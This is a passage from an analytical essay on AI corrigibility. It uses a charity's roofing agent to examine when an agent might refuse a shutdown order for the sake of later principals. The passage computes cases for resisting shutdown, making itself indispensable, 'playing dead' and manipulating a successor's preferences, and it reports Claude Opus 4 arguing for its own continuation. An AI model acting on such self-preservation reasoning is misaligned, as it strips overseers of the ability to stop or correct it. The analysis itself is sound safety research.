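An agent that serves later principals has more preferences to get wrong. The charity's agent needs an accurate model of April's director as well as March's, and April's director isn't there in March to correct it.

### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game also assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational owner.

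In the main example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

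If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and on version 2.0 she should agree, because it is worth 2. Together they average 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields 1 on average, and modern code yields 2.5 because she stops it on version 1.0. Their overall average rises to 1.75.

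Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. When neither knows everything the other does, giving her more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the system, the assistant always asks when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best plan has it run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she has less control.

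The charity is in a similar position, since the agent knows the state of the roofs and the director knows the charity's plans. If the agent can tell her everything it has observed, Garber and colleagues' result implies that it loses nothing by leaving the decision to her. A partial briefing is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the assistant from always asking to hardly ever asking. They also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one step, so the person who answers is the only person whose preferences count. April's director can't be consulted in March, and an agent that has stopped for good can't use his knowledge when it becomes available.

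### Fully updated deference

Even with a single principal, an agent that defers in order to learn may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this objection. An uncertain agent may prefer shutdown to acting on its best guess, but it could also avoid shutdown, find out what people want, and then act on that.

Suppose the agent has narrowed its principals' wishes down to two equally likely possibilities. Its best compromise between them is worth 50 on average. If it shut down, people would achieve 70 on their own, because they know which possibility is right. The agent therefore prefers shutdown to guessing. But if it could refuse to stop, find out which possibility is right and then achieve 95, it would prefer that to either. The prospect of learning later can therefore lead the agent to resist shutdown before it knows what its principals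 want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's decision about the off switch. They write that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. They left decisions over several steps to future work.

Stuart Russell, one of the game's creators, debated the objection with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, and that the robot should ask permission for it unless observing is certain to be harmless. It might not be harmless if the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops exploring when it expects no further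 useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance.

They also disagreed about what the robot would eventually believe. Russell thought the objection assumed a robot that had ruled out people's true preferences from the start. He argued that if the robot's final estimate were only 0.1% off, people would probably still do far better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky expected any learning rule that anyone can currently state to end up far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule would produce a robot that governs well rather than one that people can correct.

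Russell's reply is fairly strong for the charity, because staying on to find out what April's director wants would use the charity's money and keep contractors waiting. Yudkowsky's last point is harder to answer. An agent that defers only because its principal knows more has no reason to defer once it knows as much as she does, even if everything it has learned is true. Clark (2026) argues similarly in *The Veto Variable* that an agent has a standing incentive to weaken human oversight if it regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled. The incentive reverses if the agent is really uncertain about its goal, its uncertainty is well calibrated, and its overseers are rational enough.

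### Adding a later principal

This example has two principals and uses invented numbers. March's director orders the agent to stop, and her order shows that continuing would have a value of −10 now. Her successor, April's director, will value continuing at either +30 or −30, with equal probability, and he can stop the agent himself when he arrives. Nobody can restart the agent once it stops.

Stopping in March is worth 0. If the agent refuses, it loses 10 in March. In April it gains 30 if the new director wants it to continue, and otherwise he switches it off at no further loss. Refusing is therefore worth

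−10 + ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = +5,

and the agent refuses. It has no reason to think that he will want it running, since his two possible valuations average 0. If it knew that he would value continuing at exactly 0, refusing would be worth −10 and it would stop. The difference comes entirely from the uncertainty. If his valuation is +*s* or −*s*, refusing is worth *s*/2 − 10, so the break-even spread is 20. At a spread of 10 refusing is worth −5, and at 60 it is worth +20. The less the agent knows about April's director, the stronger its case for disobeying March's.

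The agent is applying the off-switch argument to a later principal. It wants to leave the April decision to him because he will know the answer, but it can do that only by overriding the current principal, who is ordering it to shut down. Its uncertainty about his preferences therefore weakens the case for deferring to her, even though uncertainty about her own preferences supports it.

The agent also has to trust his judgement more than the off-switch game required. If he chooses wrongly with probability ε, refusing is worth 5 − 30ε, which falls below 0 when he errs more than one time in six. An agent may also object to disobedience for its own sake. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between a history in which it tried to avoid an order and one in which it didn't. If he never erred and the agent counted its disobedience as a loss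 of 5, the two choices would tie, but a larger spread would make refusing the better choice again.

A more basic doubt is whether the loss of 10 covers only March, as the example assumes. If the director had already considered April, her March order reflects her view of the whole project, including the chance that someone might later be glad of it. An agent that then adds 15 for April counts that chance twice. This double counting is likely if she expects to be in charge in April herself, and less likely if she is about to leave and doesn't much care what her successor wants.

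### Option value and irreversible choices

*Option value* is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. In the example, keeping the agent running would be worth nothing on average to April's director if he had to decide without knowing his own preferences. Because he will know them, it is worth 15, which is the option value. The agent gives up 10 in March to preserve it.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to develop wild land. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still develop it later. If the planner will learn more about the value of the wilderness, preserving it now has extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The planner should therefore be slower to develop,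 even if they are not averse to risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year and named it the irreversibility effect. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, connects both papers with later work on business investment, where a firm may gain by waiting before it commits money it can't get back.

Environmental economists often call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and so does the agent's case for refusing. That case fails if the agent already knows that April's director will value continuing at 0, if he could restart a stopped agent without loss, or if he will know no more in April than anyone knows in March.

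The basic result concerns a choice between developing the land and leaving it alone. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can develop only part of the land. A charity can likewise shut down only part of a project.

The planner in these models has the authority to decide about the land. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore gives March's director a reason to hesitate before giving an irreversible order, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to decide for her. The agent can point out that the shutdown is permanent and that her successor may disagree. If she repeats the order, she has considered the option and given it up. An agent that still refuses needs a further argument that its estimate of the option's value should prevail over hers.

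### Would the later principal get to decide?

The agent's calculation relies on April's director being able to stop it. But he will also have successors, so the agent might refuse his order for the same reason it refused his predecessor's.

Suppose the agent would disobey an order to stop in April. Half the time the principal wants it to continue and gains 30, and the other half he wants it to stop and loses 30 because it carries on. April then averages 0, and refusing to stop in March is worth −10, because the option to stop the agent in April, which justified refusing, never existed. Refusing in March stops being worthwhile once the chance that the agent would disobey in April exceeds one in three.

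Appealing to May's director doesn't help if the agent would refuse him too. An agent that refuses every director gets an average of 0 from each month after March, however many directors follow, so it is left with the loss of 10. An agent that can predict its own behaviour should therefore stop when March's director tells it to.

The agent can reply that the two orders are different. The March order showed a loss of 10, while an order from April's director would show a loss of 30. If May's director will also value continuing at +30 or −30, the chance to serve him is worth 15, which is less than the loss of 30, so the agent would obey in April. Adding June's director raises the value of staying on to 22.5, and further directors bring it closer to 30 without ever reaching it. With these numbers, the agent can refuse in March and still expect to obey in April, so the regress objection doesn't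 refute every case for refusal.

The reply works only if the agent can tell how much its principal objects. In the off-switch game, when the principal presses the switch, the agent learns that continuing is worth less than 0 but not how much less. If the agent assumed that April's order meant a loss of 10, as March's did, it would refuse again, and April's director would lose 30.

Even if the agent could measure objections perfectly, it would obey strong ones and ignore weak ones. If April's director had an objection of 20 and two more directors were still to come, the agent would refuse him, because their 22.5 outweighs his 20. Directors would then have an incentive to exaggerate their objections, which would give the agent an incentive to discount them. Its designers could avoid this by ensuring that it obeyed in April, but whatever mechanism they used would presumably also work in March,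 so the agent would never have refused in the first place.

### Uncertainty that evidence can reduce

So far the spread of 30 has been fixed, but an ordinary agent would revise it. If April's director wrote that he didn't much mind either way, the agent might reduce the spread to 10. Refusing would then be worth −5, so the agent would stop. Harms's agent, with its fixed prior, would keep the spread at 30 and refuse.

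Fixing the prior doesn't remove the option value either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward can ignore its uncertainty and act as though the average were certain. April's valuations average 0, so an agent that couldn't learn more would stop in March. Harms's agent wouldn't, because it plans to respond to April's director once he gives his orders and so expects the full benefit of his decision.

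Arbital considers whether designers could avoid fully updated deference by making an agent believe that it can never learn what people want from observation. But the agent defers because it thinks people act on the right values, and if they do, it can learn those values by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour is unrelated to the right values, it has no reason to defer.

Letting the agent learn about later principals doesn't guarantee obedience. Suppose April's director writes instead that he definitely wants all ten roofs finished, and that this is worth 30 to him. His message removes the agent's uncertainty, and therefore the option value, but it raises the value of refusing from 5 to −10 + 30, or 20.

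## Can resources be kept for later principals if the agent stops?

The charity's agent had a case for refusing to stop in March only because nobody could restart it afterwards. If the director in April can restart the agent, he keeps his choice without the agent disobeying anyone, and he loses only what it takes to restart it.

Call this cost *c* and keep the other numbers. Refusing was worth 5, from a loss of 10 in March and an even chance of gaining 30 in April. If the agent stops instead, there is no loss in March. April's director pays *c* to restart it if he wants the work done, and otherwise leaves it off. Stopping is therefore worth

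½ × (30 − *c*),

which is more than 5 whenever *c* is below 20. With a restart cost of 4, stopping is worth 13. With a cost of 24 it is worth only 3, and the agent refuses.

How much is at stake in April doesn't affect this threshold. If the new director values continuing at +60 or −60, refusing is worth 20, stopping is worth ½ × (60 − *c*), and the break-even cost is still 20. He gets what he wants either way, so his gain cancels out, leaving a certain loss of 10 in March against an even chance of paying *c* in April. A wider spread of possible preferences strengthened the case for disobeying when shutdown was final, but it doesn't here. A lower chance that he wants the agent back favours stopping, since the charity is less likely to pay for a restart.

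But restarts can fail, which makes the stakes matter again. Suppose a restart uses no resources but works only with probability *q*. Stopping is worth 15*q*, so it beats refusing if the restart works more than one time in three. With stakes of 60, the restart has to work more than two times in three. An agent that holds something very valuable to later principals should therefore care more about whether those principals can restart it than about the resources a restart uses.

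### What the agent can hand over

Money in the charity's own bank account doesn't need an agent to protect it. If the £110,000 is in an account that only the agent can open, the agent can transfer the money or give the treasurer the password before it stops.

Other resources are useful only to the agent unless it passes them on. It may know which roofer turns up on time and which tenant can't manage ladders outside the door, and it can write much of this down. Suppose its notes would let April's director, with an ordinary project manager, get 24 of the 30 he would gain from the agent. Stopping is then worth ½ × 24, or 12, which beats refusing even if the charity deletes the agent immediately. In this example, stopping is better as long as the handover preserves at least a little over 10 of the 30. Only a restart can recover what the agent can't write down, such as its skill at planning.

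Unfinished work is a harder case because it may get worse if left unattended. Suppose a restart costs 10, a clean stop is worth 10, and the agent obeys. If rain damage to the two open roofs costs another 6, stopping is worth only 4 and the agent refuses. The director still prefers to stop, since 6 is less than the 10 she would lose in March by continuing. The agent's reason for disobeying her comes from its own decision to open the roofs without weatherproofing them. Delay may also raise the restart cost, as contractors take other jobs and the agent's information goes out of date.

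### What developers keep when they retire a model

The same question arises for real systems. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves.

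One of Anthropic's reasons for the promise is close to the restart argument. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it no ethical options. Anthropic is training models to respond better to such situations and also hopes to make retirement itself less troubling to them. In the example, the promise lowers *c* and makes a restart more likely to work, but it can influence only an agent that knows about it and believes it.

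Keeping a model's weights prevents the one irreversible loss, but it doesn't give anyone access to the model. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in line with their number. In *Model deprecations*, it says only that it hopes to make past models available again at some point. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers who ask. The company doesn't promise the same for other models. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, but doesn't commit to acting on them.

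In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Such an arrangement matters most for principals far in the future, who may want to restart the agent after the people who made the promise have gone.

The charity would also need more than the weights. A model restored from them has the abilities it had after training, but not the roof surveys, passwords or half-finished negotiations unless somebody saved those too. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* disagreed about the cost of running old models occasionally. One expected it to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. Another replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so an occasional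 run would be cheap unless the supporting software was hard to reinstall.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model. OpenAI (2026) later announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change at that time to developers' access through the API. Restoring the model required OpenAI to have kept it and to be willing to run it, but did not require the model to resist withdrawal on users' behalf.

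It matters who controls the restart. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) represents shutdown as a set of "safe states" that an agent can't leave. Designers may count handing control to humans as a safe state, and humans may later begin a new run, so even a shutdown that is final in this model needn't prevent a restart.

The model excludes a restart by the agent itself. Gunter and colleagues prove that if all nearly optimal behaviour leads to prompt shutdown in one setting, the same holds in a sufficiently similar setting, except that the agent may "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like a safe one but has a way out. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state. The charity's new director therefore has to make the decision to restart the agent. If the agent scheduled its own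 return for 1 April, it would be playing dead, however useful he might find it.

### Being informed enough to stop the agent, and safe when it stops

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what an agent must do before receiving a stop order for that order to protect people. In their model, the agent acts, a human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent responds. They distinguish the agent's response from whether the system shuts down, because an agent may stop while other agents continue the work it gave them.

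The first condition is *obedience*, which means the agent would shut down whenever the human asked, even in situations where she would not in fact ask. The second is *vigilance*, which means the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping is better for her on average than letting the agent proceed. She may also ask when stopping isn't better. The agent has to ensure that she is vigilant, so it can't use deception or threats to keep her from asking when she should.

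An agent can meet both of these conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the charity's agent strips the tiles from every unfinished roof at once. Abandoning the roofs would now leave the director 40 worse off than if she had never used the agent, while letting it finish them badly and over budget would leave her 15 worse off. A fully informed director therefore doesn't ask it to stop, and the agent avoids shutdown without disobeying or deceiving her.

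Carey and Everitt close the loophole with a third condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting down leave the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of 0. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions also leaves her no worse off than that level. She asks the agent to stop whenever stopping is better, and it does, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping, which caution guarantees is worth 0 or more.

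Caution rules out harm but allows missed opportunities. If the agent stops permanently with the roofs covered, April's director loses a chance worth 15, but stopping does not push him below the neutral level of 0. If every missed opportunity counted as harm, almost no shutdown would be cautious. Whether stopping is cautious therefore depends on where the neutral level is set. Carey and Everitt set it at whatever level of benefit the designers require, so a charity that required ten finished roofs would leave its agent very few cautious ways to stop.

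The director may order a stop on any day, so the agent has to be cautious all the time. Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem, in which everything the agent has done so far counts as its first decision. For the roofs, this means opening one at a time, keeping paid-for covers on site, updating the notes each evening, giving the treasurer access to the account from the start, and telling the director in February what a stop would involve. These precautions slow the work, but they also mean the agent can't use needing another week to stop safely as an excuse.

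Shutting down an agent that does more dangerous work takes more preparation. Carey and Everitt mention a system in charge of an electricity network, where directly cutting the system's power could do damage. They write that such a system would ideally end its influence on the world and responsibly return control to its user.

Carey and Everitt also consider what happens if the human changes her mind. An agent is *non-obstructive* if, after her values and behaviour change, she would still do at least as well with it as by shutting it down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to this property, as long as the changes don't make her less vigilant. An agent that ignores orders but correctly works out when she wants it off may serve her well until her values change, and then obstruct her. The result applies to the same director in April if she has new values. It doesn't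 settle a conflict between two directors, because the model evaluates each set of values separately and contains only one order.

Carey and Everitt admit that vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human. If designers could state that exactly, they could build an agent to maximise it and would need a shutdown button much less. Designers therefore need a substitute for caution that works without this knowledge, and Carey and Everitt suggest existing methods for limiting an agent's side effects.

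### Preserving options without knowing the aims

A robot that is rewarded only for crossing a room may break a vase on the way. Its designers can't list every object it should leave alone, so some researchers penalise the loss of options in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with every state the world could be in and measure how easily the agent could bring it about. This reachability is 1 if the world is already in that state, falls with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. They then compare the current situation with a baseline in which the agent did nothing:

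penalty = average over all states of max(baseline reachability − current reachability, 0).

If breaking the vase makes a quarter of the states permanently unreachable, and the agent could previously have reached them immediately, the penalty is 0.25. Because the formula takes a maximum, the agent is penalized for reducing reachability but neither penalized nor rewarded for increasing it.

The method is meant to protect the world's options, but it measures them by what the agent itself could do. Once the agent is off, it can't bring about ten finished roofs, though a human manager with £110,000 easily could. Whether this gives the agent a motive to stay on depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being off for that step. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the baseline already includes the shutdown, so the agent incurs no penalty for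 accepting it. It also incurs no penalty for escaping, because escape only increases what it can reach. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't deter an agent whose task gives it a reason to do so.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals, which may be random, and estimate how well it could pursue each one after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these differences, counting gains in ability as well as losses. They included gains specifically because of shutdown. A factory robot that hides from the people coming to switch it off loses no abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

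This method also measures the agent's own abilities, but it penalizes the agent for moving them away from where inaction would have left them. If inaction leads to shutdown, staying on changes those abilities enormously, so the agent receives a heavy penalty.

### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated board where an agent moves between squares. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but an off-switch ended the run unless the agent disabled it by touching it within two steps. The agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

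| Agent | What it did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Disabled the switch | Only the goal earned reward |
| Relative reachability | Disabled the switch | Staying on reduced no abilities |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Disabled the switch | Staying on reduced no abilities |
| Attainable utility, one-step comparison | Disabled the switch at the standard penalty | The comparison missed delayed effects |
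| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Disabled the switch at the standard penalty | The comparison missed delayed effects |
| Attainable utility, compared with never having acted | Left the switch alone | The penalty covered gains |
| Full attainable utility preservation | Left the switch alone | The penalty covered gains |

The delayed effects are easiest to see if the agent's only extra goal is to remain on. If each step it stays on is worth 1, and each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before (the discount factor in the experiments), disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1. The full version used a model of the board to look nine steps ahead and assumed that the agent would keep doing nothing, so it compared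 an agent that was still on with one that was off.

In this test the switch worked automatically unless the agent interfered. If the agent instead had to carry out a shutdown order, doing nothing would leave it running, and the penalty would discourage it from shutting itself down because that would be a change. Something similar happened in the experiments. Reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could pursue none of its extra goals, and when Turner and colleagues set the penalty high enough, agents never reached the goal. The researchers wanted agents that accept shutdown without seeking it, and their method seems better suited to a button that cuts the power than to an instruction the agent must execute.

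A handover raises the same difficulty. When the agent transfers the £110,000 to the treasurer, the charity keeps all its options but the agent loses most of its own. Both penalties would normally apply to the transfer, because the agent can now bring about fewer things than if it had kept the money. Designers would need to exempt the handover or include it in the default outcome.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

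*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping options open by rewarding the agent for remaining able to do whatever somebody might ask next, rather than by penalizing losses. Each possible future task is to bring about one state of the world. All the tasks are equally likely, and the agent gets more reward for those it could complete sooner. This resembles an agent waiting for April's director, and in its basic form it has the same defect.

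In one of the gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, no future task can involve the sushi, so the basic agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent changes what would happen by default for some purpose other than its present task. An agent about to be switched off has the same incentive to interfere, because shutdown would leave it unable to do any future task.

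The proposed remedy is to imagine a second agent that starts from wherever doing nothing would have led. The real agent earns credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it, and the credit is based on the slower of the two. In the default case the person eats the sushi, so the second agent can't use it and the real agent earns nothing for saving it. With exact calculation, the basic agent interfered in every run and the corrected agent in none. With a neural network estimating the rewards, the basic agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per run and the corrected agent 0.05 times. Both versions avoided the side effects in the other boards equally well.

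None of these boards had an off-switch. In settings without randomness, Krakovna and colleagues show that the corrected reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which failed the off-switch test. If the default is permanent shutdown, the imagined second agent can't do any future task, so the agent earns no credit for staying on. The correction then removes the motive to resist shutdown for the sake of future tasks, but not for the sake of the present one. If the designers instead define the default as sitting idle, the second agent can still do later tasks, so an agent that obeys a permanent shutdown loses credit. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default to future work.

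Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn waiting for instructions into a game. The agent knows which objectives are possible and how likely each one is, but a human reveals the true objective only later. One of their examples is an empty restaurant, which should prepare for a range of orders before the first customer arrives. They prove that the best plan trades off two quantities, the average reward before the announcement and the agent's average ability to pursue the possible objectives once it hears which is true. If the announcement has the same chance *p* of coming at each step, the agent should act as though each state were worth

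(1 − *p*) × average immediate reward + *p* × average value it could achieve once told.

This calculation uses the two-director example without March's loss. April's possible valuations average 0, so the first part is 0. If the announcement has a 10% daily chance of coming, each day the agent is running scores 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, and each day it is permanently off scores 0. The daily scores, weighted by the chance that the agent is still waiting, add up to 15, the option value from before.

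This game protects the agent's own abilities and, unlike attainable utility preservation, doesn't penalize the agent for increasing them. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, or may move too far away for them to reach it easily. Their game excludes the first danger by assuming the announcement arrives whatever the agent does.

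They used the game to test attainable utility preservation, revealing one of 1,000 random objectives to the agent at the tenth step. An agent with this penalty did better than an ordinary agent for 78% of the objectives on a board with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, but for only 49% on a board with a person walking back and forth. They couldn't explain the difference. The first result suggests that the penalty often keeps a board usable for unknown aims. Neither board had an off-switch, so the results don't show how an agent built to win the game would treat one.

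A measure of what people can do, with or without the agent, would fit the charity better. The agent would still have a motive to stay on, since Heitzig and Potham's robot protects itself because its help adds to human power. But the motive would weaken as the handover improved. Once the notes let April's director get 24 of his 30 without the agent, keeping it available gives him only 6 more. If the agent counts its own abilities instead, good notes don't weaken the motive, because it can't do anything while it is off.

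## How much should later principals weigh against the present one?

Good notes and an easy restart reduce what later principals lose when the agent stops, but they rarely eliminate the loss. The agent still has to weigh the remaining loss against the present order. The earlier calculations treated a loss to April's director as exactly as bad as the same loss to March's, and the agent refused partly because of this equal weighting.

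Let *w* be the weight on April's director, with March's director fixed at 1. When nobody can restart the agent, refusing costs March's director 10 and gives April's director an average gain of 15, so its weighted value is

15*w* − 10.

The agent refuses shutdown if *w*, the weight of later principals relative to the present one, is more than two-thirds. At equal weight, refusing is worth 5, as before. If principals count for less the later they come, the answer depends on how fast the weight falls. If later principals count for nothing in their own right, the agent accepts shutdown unless March's director has asked it to look after her successor.

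### Equal weight

The date when a principal takes over seems a poor reason to care less about them. The director who takes over in April will have the same duties to the same tenants as the director in March, and he will live with the results for longer.

Equal weight can also protect people from themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. An assistant that serves only the present Alice will place the order, but one that weighs her past, present and future selves equally might refuse, since her earlier self wanted that and several later selves may be glad of it.

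The philosopher Simon Goldstein has proposed a similar principle for how an agent makes decisions. An ordinary agent judges every option by its present goal, whereas Goldstein's agent uses a weighted average of its present goal and the goal it would have afterwards. He takes the idea from *Choosing for Changing Selves*, in which Richard Pettigrew considers how people should make decisions, such as which career to pursue, that will change what they value.

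In Goldstein's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, values each at 1, and will make 500 more if nobody interferes. Its designers now want staples and offer it a new goal that values each staple at 10. If it accepts, it will make 500 staples. Under its present goal, accepting is worth 500 and refusing is worth 1,000, so an ordinary agent refuses. Under the new goal, the 500 staples are worth 5,000. With equal weights on the two goals, accepting averages 2,750 and refusing is worth 1,000, so Goldstein's agent lets its designers change it.

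The agent has to trust the designers to install the goal they promised, and the new goal has to give higher scores for comparably difficult work. Goldstein calls the second condition sweetening. Both conditions concern the agent's goals rather than its principals', but the two coincide if each new principal sets the agent's goal.

A stop command is harder for this agent to accept than a new goal. Suppose the designers order it to shut down for good after the first 500 paperclips. It will have no later goal to include in the average, so stopping scores 500 and continuing scores 1,000, and it refuses. The designers could first give it a goal that values being off at *X*. Stopping then scores the average of 500 and *X*, which exceeds 1,000 only if *X* is more than 1,500. The agent therefore resists shutdown if *X* is below 1,500 and has a reason to get itself shut down if *X* is higher.

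Goldstein also values corrections other than shutdown. Switching off an AI that runs a hospital or an electricity grid could do a lot of harm, and changing its goal while it stays on might be safer. His proposal suits that case better than the charity case, where the director wants the agent to stop.

The agent also gains whenever its next goal is easier to satisfy, so it has a reason to rewrite its goal or manipulate people into doing so. Goldstein offers two remedies. The first, following Pettigrew, gives less weight to future selves whose values differ greatly from the present self's. To leave the agent indifferent between paperclips and staples, the present goal must get about 89% of the weight if the new goal values each staple at 10, and about 99% if it values each at 100. The second counts future goals only when the agent can reach them with little effort, so designers can make the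 changes they want easy and other changes difficult. Goldstein admits that the agent might still constantly nudge people in ways that each take little effort, and suggests using both remedies together.

The first remedy gives up equal weight. Goldstein also assumes that the agent gives no weight to its past goals, because any such weight would limit how far people could change it. Harms's equal average has that limit because orders never lapse under it.

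### When the agent can change what people want

People's preferences can be manipulated, just as an agent's goals can. Carroll and colleagues model a person whose way of scoring events depends on their current state of mind, which an AI can influence. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores being shown them at −100 now, but if the AI shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and scores each further showing at +100.

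If the AI judges each step by Bob's preferences at that step, showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy is to keep showing them whenever there are more than two steps, because the later Bobs, who are truly satisfied, outnumber the Bob who objected.

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out believing them, the AI will keep feeding them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in a therapy chatbot whose developers train it on what a user called Charlie wants at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them.

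Final preferences are no safer to rely on. Alice's assistant might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She could end up content with her diet, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, all of them flawed. Some reward the AI for influencing people in undesirable ways, and others are so cautious that in many situations they allow the AI only to do nothing. The mathematics can't always show which preferences deserve authority, because the same numbers in Bob's example would also fit a story in which the influence looks welcome.

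They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life he had wanted. Neither version of him has been brainwashed, and it is hard to say which one the assistant should serve.

At the charity, giving later principals equal weight gives the agent a motive to refuse to stop and then win over the person who will judge the refusal. April's director was equally likely to want the work continued or ended. If the agent can raise the chance that he wants it continued to 90% by spending March persuading him, refusing is worth −10 + 0.9 × 30, or 17, instead of 5. Even sincere thanks from him in April would be poor evidence that the agent was right to disobey.

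Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it. That is reasonable, but people can also tell a friend to leave them alone, so the comparison is less reassuring when the helper is deciding whether to accept an order to stop.

### Declining weight

As a compromise, the agent could give principals less weight the further they are from the present. The present director would count most, her successor next month would count somewhat, and a director ten years away would hardly count. Old orders would lose weight in the same way, so a principal who once asked for paperclips could change her mind. Unlike an agent that ignores later principals, this one would still have some reason to hesitate before destroying something they will need.

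The ten-slice example shows how fast the weight has to fall. Remove the end date, so that there is always another principal to serve, and let each later one order a shutdown with probability *q*. Give the present slice a weight of 1, the next a weight of γ, the one after that γ², and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Obeying scores 1 for the present slice and nothing afterwards. An agent that refuses every shutdown order scores nothing now and 1 − *q*, on average, for each later slice, which adds up to

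(1 − *q*) × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = (1 − *q*) × γ/(1 − γ).

Obeying is at least as good when this sum is no more than 1, which means

γ ≤ 1/(2 − *q*).

With *q* at 0.1, the discount factor can be at most about 0.53. This limit is the same if the agent plans to refuse this order and obey the next one, so promising to obey next time doesn't make refusing now any more or less attractive.

A factor of 0.53 is steep. If the charity's agent starts a new step each day, a principal one week away counts for about 1% as much as today's. At the threshold, the person giving the order has to hold about 47% of the total weight, almost as much as all later principals combined.

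The requirement becomes stricter if the agent also gives weight to past orders. If February's director ordered all ten roofs finished, and the agent gives her a weight of γ too, the threshold drops from 0.53 to 0.4.

A handover relaxes it. Suppose that each later principal can achieve a share *h* of what they want while the agent is off. The threshold becomes 1/(2 − *q* − *h*), which gives these results with *q* at 0.1:

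| Share achieved without the agent | Highest discount factor at which the agent obeys |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Half | 0.71 |
| Four-fifths | 0.91 |
| Nine-tenths or more | Any factor below 1 |

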